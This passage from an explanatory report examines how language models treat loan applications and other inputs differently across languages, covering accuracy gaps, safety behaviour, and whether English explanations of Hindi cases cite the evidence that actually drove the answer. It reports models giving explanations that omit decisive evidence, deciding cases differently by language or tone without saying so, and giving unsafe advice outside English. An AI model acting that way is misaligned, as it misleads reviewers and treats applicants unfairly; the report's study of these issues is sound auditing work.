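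A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

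There is some direct evidence that auditors benefit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into open-weight models. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. A simpler tool may therefore work better when an auditor already knows what to look for.

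The most serious objection is that these methods can find convincing patterns where there is nothing to explain. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. An auditor should therefore ask for the same analysis of a random network, and for a test of what happens when randomly chosen features are suppressed. Tatsat and Shater ran the second check on their probe and found that suppressing random features had negligible effects.

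The provider may also be the only party able to run the analysis, and it has an interest in the result. If it reported that it had found the "recent immigrant" feature and reversed refusals by suppressing it, that would be strong evidence of a problem, especially if matched applications confirmed it. Its report of having looked for such a feature and found none would be much weaker evidence that there was no problem.

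## How does a model's behaviour change with the language?

An auditor who runs the Hindi application and an accurate English translation through the same model may get two different recommendations. On multiple-choice exams, the best current models score almost as well in Hindi as in English. The gaps are much larger on long tasks, in less widely used languages and on cheaper models. Even a model that scores the same in two languages can decide many individual cases differently depending on the language.

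### Accuracy by language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, gives each model's score on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages as a percentage of the same model's score in English. These are five of them:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
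| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

A lender that picks a smaller model to save money loses far more accuracy in Yoruba than in Spanish. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, more than doubling its errors. The scores come from the highest reasoning setting, which a lender might not pay for on every file.

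In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found similar progress across several companies' models. They asked 20 models each question ten times per language and estimated how much of a model's success in one language carries over to others. A score of 0.93 means that if a model always answers a question correctly in English, it answers correctly about 93% of the time in another language. On a broad exam in 28 other languages, the median score rose from 0.75 for older models to 0.93 for a group of newer ones. On school maths problems, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Some of this improvement may be due to test questions leaking into the training data.

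The models made no such progress in recalling facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language. Their average score was 0.79 when the two languages shared a script and 0.62 when they did not. Bajpai and colleagues think this matters less in practice because a model can search for facts. But a lender's model may have to match names across scripts, for example when an employer's name is in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, on the application and in Latin letters on a bank statement.

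Models still perform much worse in languages with little written material online. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 with widely used languages and 79.4 with poorly resourced ones, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. On the harder texts in *M-GATE* (2026), another translation test, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 in Maltese but 0.63 in Quechua, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.64.

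A lender also cannot assume that a model built for its region will do better. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Sarvam 30B, which had India-specific training, with Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B on factual questions. Gemma led in all ten languages, by as much as 28.3 percentage points in Hindi. The paper also found that English was no longer always a model's best language, though models still scored lower in most Indian languages than in English.

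### Longer tasks

Processing a loan file is more like an agent's task than an exam question, because it requires finding documents, following instructions and writing a reply. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) translated a set of agent tasks into ten languages. The agent works in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and passes a task if it succeeds in any of three attempts.

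| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% |

All seven agents did worse outside English, and the drop was concentrated in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The best-of-three score understates Claude's drop, which was 9.1 points on that measure, 14.0 on a single attempt, and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed. A lender that runs each file once would probably see a drop closer to 14 points.

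Caciolai and colleagues traced a sample of Claude's failures and attributed 55% of the gap between its performance in English and other languages to the model, 35% to bad translations of the tasks and 10% to the automated grader. In one task, the translation turned the "titles" of calendar events into job titles in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and Claude failed every time in all three. Among the failures attributed to the model, mistakes in counting and sorting hardly increased outside English, but agents more often took the wrong number of actions or wrote an inadequate reply.

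A larger model doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between English and other languages. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the model with the lowest average score and 12.7 for the one with the highest, which was also the largest. The largest model solved 31.6% of tasks in English and 9.2% in Hindi. Bajpai and colleagues warn that raw gaps tend to widen simply because English scores rise. As a share of the English score, the other languages did slightly better on the largest model, at about 60% compared with 55% on the lowest-scoring one, but they were still very far behind English.

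### Why equal accuracy is not equal treatment

Suppose a lender tests its model on 100 past applications with known correct answers, once in Hindi and once in English. The model gets 90 right in each language, so the lender reports that language makes no difference.

The model made ten mistakes in each language, but not necessarily on the same people. For yes-or-no decisions,

cases decided differently = errors in Hindi + errors in English − 2 × cases wrong in both

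because when both answers are wrong, they are the same answer.

| Cases wrong in both languages | Cases decided differently |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 1, as expected if the errors were unrelated | 18 |
| 0 | 20 |

If a model is 90% accurate in each of two languages, up to one applicant in five could get a different decision because of the language. This maximum falls as accuracy rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on the general-knowledge exam across 42 languages. Two languages with that accuracy could still differ on up to 12% of the questions.

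The errors may also favour one group. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants should get a loan. In Hindi the model wrongly refuses ten of them, and in English it wrongly approves ten of the other 50, so it approves 40 applications in Hindi and 60 in English. If each of the 20 differences were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all of them would go against Hindi would be about one in a million.

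A method can appear to make a model more consistent across languages merely because it makes the model more accurate, so *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares the consistency of methods separately for questions the model answers correctly in both languages, in one or in neither. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models in six languages and found that larger models were more accurate, but that several of them still varied noticeably between languages.

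Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked leading models how they would vote in 48 Swiss national referendums. The government publishes its own summary of each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the test did not depend on machine translation. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, or 47 of 48, while Mistral Large did so on only half. These rates come from one run per language, so some of the differences may be random. GPT-5.4 may also have been consistent partly because it learned the results in training. Its German answers matched the actual outcome of 97.9% of the votes, and a model that had learned the outcomes would tend to repeat them in any language. A lender's model would have no published results to draw on, so it may be less consistent across languages.

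Different answers in different languages are not always a fault, since good medical advice may depend on which treatments are available locally. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume medical answers should be identical in every language, and that some tests reuse Spanish physicians' answers without asking doctors elsewhere. But in the lending case, the applicant, the lender and the law are the same in both versions, so only the language could explain a consistent difference.

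### Refusals and safeguards

Providers train models to refuse some requests and handle others with care, but this training may work less well outside English. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, examined this together in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the answers.

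Averaged across the languages, one model gave safe and relevant answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results outside English were usually slightly worse, but within about 10% to 15% of the English figures. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages. When the English and non-English results differed, more than 80% of the differences came from the answers themselves rather than from differences between human graders. The two models are now old and the institutes generally ran each test only once, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

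*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports the institutes' next exercise, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The pattern was less regular than before. One agent was safer in English than in most other languages, but the other was not. One agent almost always replied in the language of the task, but the other did so only about half the time in Telugu, so an applicant could get an explanation in a language they cannot read.

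The institutes also tested whether language models could replace the human graders. In the agent tests, the two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where a lender might most need automated grading. A lender that uses a second LLM to check its Hindi files should first have Hindi speakers review that LLM's judgments.

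Linguists who work with refugees found failures that an exam would miss. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes 655 evaluations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani, each compared with English. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)*, experts wrote the 120 prompts to reflect what migrants and asylum seekers need to know. All three models were less accurate and less useful outside English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto.

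In one scenario, an undocumented person who could not see a doctor asked for herbal remedies for chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list any and warned that the symptoms were serious. In the other languages, it always gave the list. A Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. A general accuracy score would not reveal either failure. An automated grader found 159 differences in tone and empathy where linguists found 241, and it sometimes reported a safety warning that the answer did not contain. The models tested are no longer current, and the linguists judged written scenarios, not conversations with refugees.

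### Decisions about people who write differently

The way someone writes can also affect a model's decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B loan applications with the same facts in formal and casual wording. Formal wording raised the approval rate by 4.4 percentage points across 1,490 cases, and the model's reasoning mentioned the tone only 2.4% of the time. In one example, the decision changed even though both versions listed an income of $197,930 and a credit score of 743.

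Translating the Hindi application can therefore change the result even if every fact is correct. A translator who turns a chatty letter into formal English may improve the applicant's chances. If the lender then compares the two versions, it will partly be measuring the difference in tone.

Other studies found related effects of style and dialect within a single language. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used real conversations to study medical advice, legal information, salary recommendations and eligibility for government benefits, and found that models' answers depended on how the user wrote. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) includes a test in which a model suggests which of two writers should apply for work as a farmworker and which as a psychiatrist. These results make a similar effect between Hindi and English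 plausible, but neither study measured it.

### Causes

Models learn from text, and most languages have little of it online. Respond Crisis Translation puts English at more than 55% of internet content and the next language at 5%. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) attributes much of the gap it found between languages to unequal training data. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Wolof, which has far less material, had some of the weakest results in the report's tests.

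The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can add to the disadvantage. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists inadequate tokenisation among the causes of misinterpretation. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that are frequent in a large sample. If the sample is mostly English, "application" becomes a single token. The Hindi word for it, आवेदन, takes 15 bytes, three for each of its five characters, and a tokeniser that had seen no Hindi would cut it into 15 tokens. Newer tokenisers do much better, but Hindi text still often needs more tokens than its English equivalent.

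Text that uses more tokens costs more to process and fills more of the limit on text length. Before Caciolai and colleagues raised that limit, some open-weight agents ran out of space on up to 44% of their runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Chinese. Tokenisation is a likely reason, although agents may also have taken more steps in those languages. If a lender uses a model with a fixed limit, the last pages of a Hindi application could be cut off even though the English version fits.

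Safety research has concentrated on English too. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received very little attention. Training in one language does not affect all languages equally. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests using only English examples. The trained model then answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian questions in the user's language less often, with drops of nearly 40%.

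Test results can be misleading because many tests are translated from English. Translation errors make models look worse than they are, as in Meta's calendar task. But translated questions can also make models look better than they are, because the questions are usually in clean, standard language. Real applicants may mix Hindi with English, use dialect or type Hindi in Latin letters. Anthropic recommends using a language's own script for the best results, but a lender cannot control how its applicants write.

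### What happens inside the model

Models seem to handle much of a text's meaning in a form shared across languages. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) reviews studies in which sentences with the same meaning activated similar neurons in different languages. Neurons specific to one language were especially common in the first and last layers, and researchers could change the output language by altering these neurons. In the middle layers, the activations for other languages moved closer to those for English.

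The shared concepts may resemble English simply because most of the training text was English, so the resemblance does not mean that the model translates everything into English before thinking. Some of the work Resck and colleagues review also suggests that languages share the neurons used for reasoning more than those that store knowledge. That would fit the results from Google DeepMind, where reasoning carried over well between languages but facts did not. Most of this research covers well-resourced languages, so the findings may not hold for Wolof or Quechua.

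Shared concepts do not guarantee equal treatment either. The model has information about which language the applicant used, since it can reply in that language. In Anthropic's experiment with a Spanish passage, described in the previous section, changing the model's concept of the language altered some answers but not the language in which it continued the text. A lending model could process an applicant's debts identically in Hindi and English and still base its decision partly on the language.

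A model may also write its reasoning in a different language from the prompt. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it warned that the model might reason in English when a user wrote in another language. Bajpai and colleagues checked whether models first translate a question into English and did not see them translate whole prompts. However, Gemini models wrote about 5% more reasoning for maths problems in languages other than English, and 15% to 20% more in most other tests. Some of that extra text probably came from moving between languages, so a lender that caps the length of reasoning may disadvantage applicants who write in Hindi.

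### What a lender has to test in each language

A refusal letter that gives the applicant's debts as the reason is misleading if the model regularly approves applicants with the same debts in English, and so is a public statement that the system assesses income, debts and credit history if the language also affects the result. The lender cannot know whether either explanation is true until it has compared the model's decisions across languages, and a good result in Hindi is very weak evidence of how the model behaves in Yoruba.

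The lender should start with real applications in each language, including informal ones, and have them translated by people who preserve the tone as well as the facts. It then runs each version several times. If the model's decision changes on 3% of files when the lender runs the same Hindi text twice, and on 9% when it runs the Hindi and then the English, language probably accounts for most of the changes between Hindi and English. The lender should also count how many decisions changed from approval to refusal and how many from refusal to approval. This test is much more practical than measuring accuracy, because the lender doesn't need to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

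The test needs enough files, because even if 300 pairs produce no disagreements, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would affect 100 people in every 10,000. Where the lender knows the right answer, it should report wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

Someone who reads the language also has to check what the model extracted from the file, for example whether it recorded *dedh lakh* as 100,000 instead of 150,000. The English summary for the loan officer needs a separate test, because a model can make a fair recommendation and still write a slanted summary. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) examined decisions and summaries separately for this kind of bias.

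Finally, the lender has to test the rest of the system. It should check that long applications fit within the limit, that replies come back in the applicant's language, and that safety filters do not block ordinary requests more often in one language than in another. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a simple design for testing filters, with 30 asylum scenarios in both English and Farsi and the filter's rules in both languages. A lender could do the same with loan applications. It would have to repeat all these tests whenever the provider changes the model.

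## What happens when the explanation is in a different language from the case?

An English-pivot explanation is an explanation written in English for an input in another language. The loan officer in the Hindi case relied on one, and many organisations do the same because their reviewers and auditors read English. These explanations can mistranslate facts. Less obviously, asking a model to explain itself in English can change which parts of a Hindi text it cites as evidence.

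### An experiment on the language of explanations

The most direct evidence comes from the May 2026 study by Banerjee and colleagues. The study tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion weights. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking a claim against a passage, and recognising hate speech. The researchers machine-translated public English test sets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

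For each text, a model had to choose a label, copy one to three short passages that supported it, and write a few sentences of explanation. Some runs paired an English text with an English explanation. Others paired a text in one of the other four languages with an explanation in the same language, or with one in English. The copied passages always stayed in the language of the text, so the researchers could test them in the same way each time. They masked the passages to see how often the answer changed (comprehensiveness), and masked everything else to see how often it stayed the same (sufficiency). These are the results for Hindi texts:

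| Task | Model | Comprehensiveness, explained in Hindi | Comprehensiveness, explained in English | Sufficiency, explained in Hindi | Sufficiency, explained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 0.719 | 0.461 | 0.253 | 0.387 |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 0.678 | 0.604 | 0.271 | 0.334 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen | 0.579 | 0.101 | 0.334 | 0.612 |
| Fact-checking | Llama | 0.247 | 0.199 | 0.621 | 0.674 |
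| Hate speech | Qwen | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.312 | 0.361 |
| Hate speech | Llama | 0.820 | 0.804 | 0.159 | 0.178 |

Asking for the explanation in English changed accuracy by less than 0.01 in every comparison. But comprehensiveness fell in all 24 comparisons across the four languages, three tasks and two models, and 19 of these falls were statistically significant. The largest was in Qwen's fact-checking in Hindi, where masking the cited words changed 57.9% of answers when the explanation was in Hindi and 10.1% when it was in English. The fall was much larger for Qwen than for Llama, at 0.21 and 0.08 respectively when the published differences are averaged.

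A reviewer who goes by how convincing an explanation is may prefer the English one, even though the words it cites had less effect on the answer. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the cited words overlapped with those that human annotators had relied on. If the annotators relied on six words and the model cited four, three of them the same, the score is 2 × 3 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. This overlap rose in 16 of the 24 comparisons when explanations switched to English. Bilingual raters also tended to find explanations more convincing when the overlap was higher (correlation 0.67).

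### The umbrella and the slur

In one Hindi example, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. Qwen was asked whether it follows that she used an umbrella because of the rain, and it answered yes. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it cited both the rain and her taking the umbrella, and masking both phrases changed the answer to "neutral". When it explained its answer in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that phrase did not change the answer. The English explanation reads well, but it omits the phrase about taking the umbrella, which probably affected the answer most.

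The example may not be typical. An appendix to the paper uses an almost identical sentence, without the part about leaving the house. For that sentence, the model cites both phrases whichever language it explains in.

One Chinese post uses a slur for a group of people, calls them trash and says they should get out of the city. Llama labelled it hate speech. When it explained the label in Chinese, it cited the slur and the word "trash", and masking those words lowered the label to offensive. When it explained the label in English, it cited more of the post but left out the slur. Masking the cited words then did not change the label, apparently because the slur was enough by itself.

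Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific expressions get lost when a model explains them in English. A loan application could contain similar expressions, such as a local word for an informal loan between relatives. They also conclude that English explanations of hate speech agree less with human annotators, but in their published scores, agreement fell in four of the eight comparisons and rose in the other four.

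### How asking for English changes the evidence

The instruction to explain in English is in the prompt before the model writes anything, so it can affect which Hindi words the model copies as well as the language of the sentences that follow. In the umbrella example, the model had to add a second phrase or stop. A small shift in the probabilities at that point would be enough to drop the umbrella from the evidence.

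Banerjee and colleagues also tried asking for the explanation before the evidence, and Qwen's scores for English explanations changed by no more than 0.008. Rewording the prompt made little difference either. On Hindi sentence pairs, comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across five wordings, while the gap between Hindi and English explanations was 0.258. A lender therefore cannot avoid the problem just by asking for the evidence first if the same prompt then asks for an explanation in English.

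### How strong the evidence is

The models received the same Hindi texts whichever language they had to explain in, so translation errors in the test sets cannot easily account for the difference. Bilingual reviewers also checked 50 translations per language and judged that 86% to 92% fully preserved the meaning. But text translated from English tends to be plain and standard, and none of the tasks resembles a multi-page loan application. Real Hindi applications might make the problem worse, because they contain more expressions that are hard to put into English, but the study did not test this.

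The masking tests raise more serious doubts. In 49 of the 54 published combinations of task, model and language pairing, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to between 0.84 and 1.00. This could happen if the models give a default answer, such as "neutral", whenever much of the text is masked. Cases originally answered "neutral" would then count only towards sufficiency, and all others only towards comprehensiveness, so the two scores would add up to 1 whichever words the model cited.

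A default answer alone would not explain why the language of the explanation mattered, but the instruction to write in English might also change how a model responds to masked text. The researchers could check this by masking the words cited under the Hindi instruction while giving the model the English instruction. They could also mask the same number of random words, a comparison the paper does not report. Until someone runs these checks, the rise in sufficiency adds little to the evidence from comprehensiveness, because the two scores are closely linked.

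The study also did not pair English texts with Hindi explanations, so it cannot show whether the mismatch causes the problem or whether English explanations are loosely tied to the evidence in general. Some of its results suggest the latter. Banerjee and colleagues expected the all-English pairing to give roughly the best scores, but in 18 of 24 comparisons comprehensiveness was higher when the text and explanation were both in another language. Qwen scored only 0.271 on fact-checking when both were in English. Either way, the lender has reason to distrust an English explanation of a Hindi application, but it may also need to check the explanations of its English applications.

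### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on a larger model. The closest study, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), separately varied the language of a moral dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, in English and Chinese. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language changed the share of people judged to be in the wrong by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. For Claude, the share changed by less than 3 points in both cases, while for Ernie 4.5 it changed by more than 20 when the reasoning language changed.

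Judging by these figures, the reasoning language seems to matter about twice as much as the dilemma's language, but they compare overall rates. When Li and colleagues counted individual verdicts that changed, the two languages had similar effects on the Reddit dilemmas for all nine models. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language changed clearly more verdicts than changing the reasoning language for four of the models. Probably, changing the reasoning language pushed verdicts more consistently in one direction, while the changes caused by the dilemma's language partly cancelled out. The models' Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma.

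Li and colleagues' results raise a separate concern for the lender, that asking a model to reason in English may change the recommendation itself. They did not test whether the stated reasons were faithful, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the drop in comprehensiveness.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the same questions in seven languages, including Hindi. They compared the models' written reasoning only where both answers were correct. They matched up the steps and scored how much content two pieces of reasoning shared, where 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is about as close as a translation. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

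As a control, Sun and colleagues reworded some of the English questions and compared the model's reasoning for the two English versions. For 272 of 337 questions, the reasoning was more similar between the two English versions than between English and another language, but the average difference in similarity was only 0.09. A good part of the variation in a model's stated reasons therefore has nothing to do with which language is used. The study shows that applicants with the same correct result could receive noticeably different reasons, though it doesn't claim that the reasoning in any language is faithful.

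### Other methods in other languages

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that importance scores were less faithful for larger multilingual models than for comparable models trained on one language.

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested importance scores without deleting any words. They matched the words of a text with those of its translation and compared the scores. The methods that did best on this test were not the ones that agreed best with people's choices. The test avoids the problems of masked text, but it assumes that the model uses the same evidence in both languages, which a lender cannot assume when checking whether its model treats Hindi differently.

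Counterfactuals are also harder to write in some languages. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models edit short texts so that a separate, much smaller classifier would change its answer. When the texts were sentence pairs, 50.9% of Llama 3.3-70B's English edits changed the answer, compared with 41.3% in Hindi and 34.4% in Swahili. On the easier task of sorting texts by topic, Hindi edits worked almost as often as English ones, and Swahili edits worked more often. Writing the edit in English and then translating it usually worked more often than editing directly in the other language, but the results were on average about 15% less similar to the original. An applicant who received a translated counterfactual could have trouble telling the change that mattered from changes introduced by the translation.

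*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 70 billion weights. The models often reasoned in English even when told to use the language of the question. Starting the reasoning for them in that language worked much better but often reduced accuracy. On a general-knowledge exam in Hindi, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 70% to 54%, while the score of a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65% to 75%.

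Zhao and colleagues also inserted a wrong number into the last sentence of the reasoning on maths problems. One 32-billion-parameter model gave that number as its answer in 12% of cases in English, 56% in Bengali and 60% in Swahili. They interpret this as the model relying more on its written reasoning outside English, which would make that reasoning a better guide to the answer. The results could equally mean that the model is worse at noticing mistakes in Bengali and Swahili.

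### What the law requires

The GDPR requires both privacy notices and explanations of automated decisions to be in intelligible, plain language, but it does not specify which language. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data-protection authorities, said in its guidelines on transparency that a controller should provide an accurate, natural-sounding translation when it targets people who speak another language. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018 (EDPB, *Transparency*, 2018). They are influential but not binding.

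The Dutch authority took a similar view in 2021 when it fined TikTok €750,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA* (2021), TikTok had given its privacy statement in English to Dutch users, many of them young children. Deceptive Design's *TikTok's ex officio investigation by Dutch DPA* reports that the authority read "intelligible" as requiring a translation into the language the users speak. The authority considered it irrelevant that some Dutch children know English well.

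The applicant's claim to an explanation in Hindi depends largely on why the application was in Hindi. A lender that offers a Hindi form or advertises in Hindi is targeting Hindi speakers and would find an English-only explanation hard to defend. The claim is much weaker if the lender does business only in German and the applicant chose to write in Hindi. The TikTok case also concerned children and a general notice, so it is only a rough guide to what an adult borrower can expect in a letter.

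The AI Act deals mainly with the language of the provider's documents. Recital 72 calls for instructions in a language that deployers can easily understand, as determined by the member state. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can comprehend, but doesn't mention language. Article 21 lets a national authority demand documents in an official EU language that it understands. Both articles are among those the EU has postponed. These rules help the loan officer and the authority, not the applicant. Article 86 does not specify a language for the explanation.

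US federal lending law generally allows lenders to translate notices but does not require them to. Under Regulation B, a lender may send disclosures in another language if it provides them in English on request. In 2021 the CFPB issued a statement encouraging lenders to serve customers with limited English, but it appears to have withdrawn the statement in May 2025 along with its circulars on AI.

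Some states go further. California requires many businesses that negotiate mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to translate the resulting contract, but that rule does not help a refused applicant who speaks Hindi. The state's privacy regulations are more flexible, requiring a business to offer its notices in the languages in which it ordinarily gives Californians contracts and other information. This should include the new notice about automated decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI act, since replaced, had a similar rule for explaining adverse decisions, so deployers should check whether the final rules under the new act include one.

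The clearest US rule on machine translation is a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language. A hospital's reasons for refusing a treatment would probably need this review, but a lender's refusal letter would not. The federal government has since retreated from language assistance more generally, and in March 2025 the president revoked an order that had told agencies to improve access for people with limited English. That did not repeal the health regulation, but a hospital should confirm that the review requirement is still in force.

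Canada's Official Languages Act lets people deal with many federal offices in English or French, so those offices must be able to explain a refused benefit in either language. Quebec law gives consumers a right to service in French, although it is less clear how it applies to federally regulated banks. Neither law entitles an applicant to an explanation in Hindi or has a specific rule on human review of machine translation.

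### Three designs for the lender

The lender could have the model explain the refusal in Hindi, have it explain in English and translate the result, or do both and compare. In each case, the lender should get the model's recommendation first and keep it fixed, because asking for an explanation can change the recommendation.

An explanation in Hindi gives the applicant reasons they can read and, on the evidence from Banerjee and colleagues, should cite words that mattered more to the model's answer. Those words may still have had little effect. On Hindi fact-checking, masking the words Llama cited changed only a quarter of its answers, even when it explained in Hindi. The model may also have reasoned in another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model mostly answered maths problems in the user's language, but often reasoned in English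 or Chinese when the problem was in a language such as Arabic or Bengali.

The lender could require reasoning in Hindi as well, at some risk to accuracy. In *MET* (2026), researchers made a small model reason about moral questions in the user's language, and its average score fell by 2.2 points. After special training, it reasoned in that language about 90% of the time without being forced to, and scored 1.2 points higher than the original. Such training is rarely possible with a rented model.

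More seriously, the officer cannot check the explanation in this design without a reliable translation of the cited passages or a colleague who reads Hindi.

Explaining in English suits the officer and may also improve the model's reasoning. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that forcing a model to reason in German about German documents worked no better than its usual English reasoning. However, *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* also found that models sometimes made errors when translating a question into English that they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

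Banerjee and colleagues give an example from banking. A customer writes in a mix of Hindi and English that a payment through UPI, India's instant payment system, has left their account but has not arrived. The model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, so the support team may wrongly assume that the customer still has the money.

A translator working only from that summary could accurately translate the wrong account into Hindi. The same would happen if the English explanation cited the applicant's debts when the home district had caused the refusal. To catch a misread fact, the person reviewing the translation needs the original application as well as the English text. Even then, the reviewer cannot tell whether the debts influenced the model, so the lender still has to change the cited facts and rerun the application. This design is the hardest of the three to justify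 for a refusal letter, because it adds a translation step without correcting earlier errors.

Doing both lets the lender notice problems that neither explanation would reveal alone, if it compares the passages they cite rather than the general impression they give. Sun and colleagues found that 52% to 67% of the pairs of reasoning in the top quarter for overall similarity were outside the top quarter for matching steps. For example, a Hindi and an English explanation could both discuss income and debts in the same tone, while only the Hindi one cites the home district.

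Some disagreement will be random, so the lender also needs to know how often two Hindi explanations of the same refusal cite different main passages.

A model can repeat the same mistake in both languages, so the comparison is more useful for choosing which files a person should check than for confirming that an explanation is right. Sun and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered identically in English and in Chinese or Spanish. The quarter of pairs with the least similar reasoning contained 44% of the shared wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This was largely because hard questions produced both errors and dissimilar reasoning, but a lender would want a person to look at hard cases anyway.

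Producing both explanations for every file costs more and requires enough Hindi readers to resolve disagreements between them. A lender could reasonably explain every refusal in Hindi, with a checked translation of the cited passages for the officer, and add the English version for a sample of files and for any refusal that an applicant disputes. When the two versions disagree, the lender should change the facts that only one version cites, rerun the Hindi application, and base the letter on the results rather than on whichever version is easier to defend.

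## Which notices, documents and records should accompany the system?

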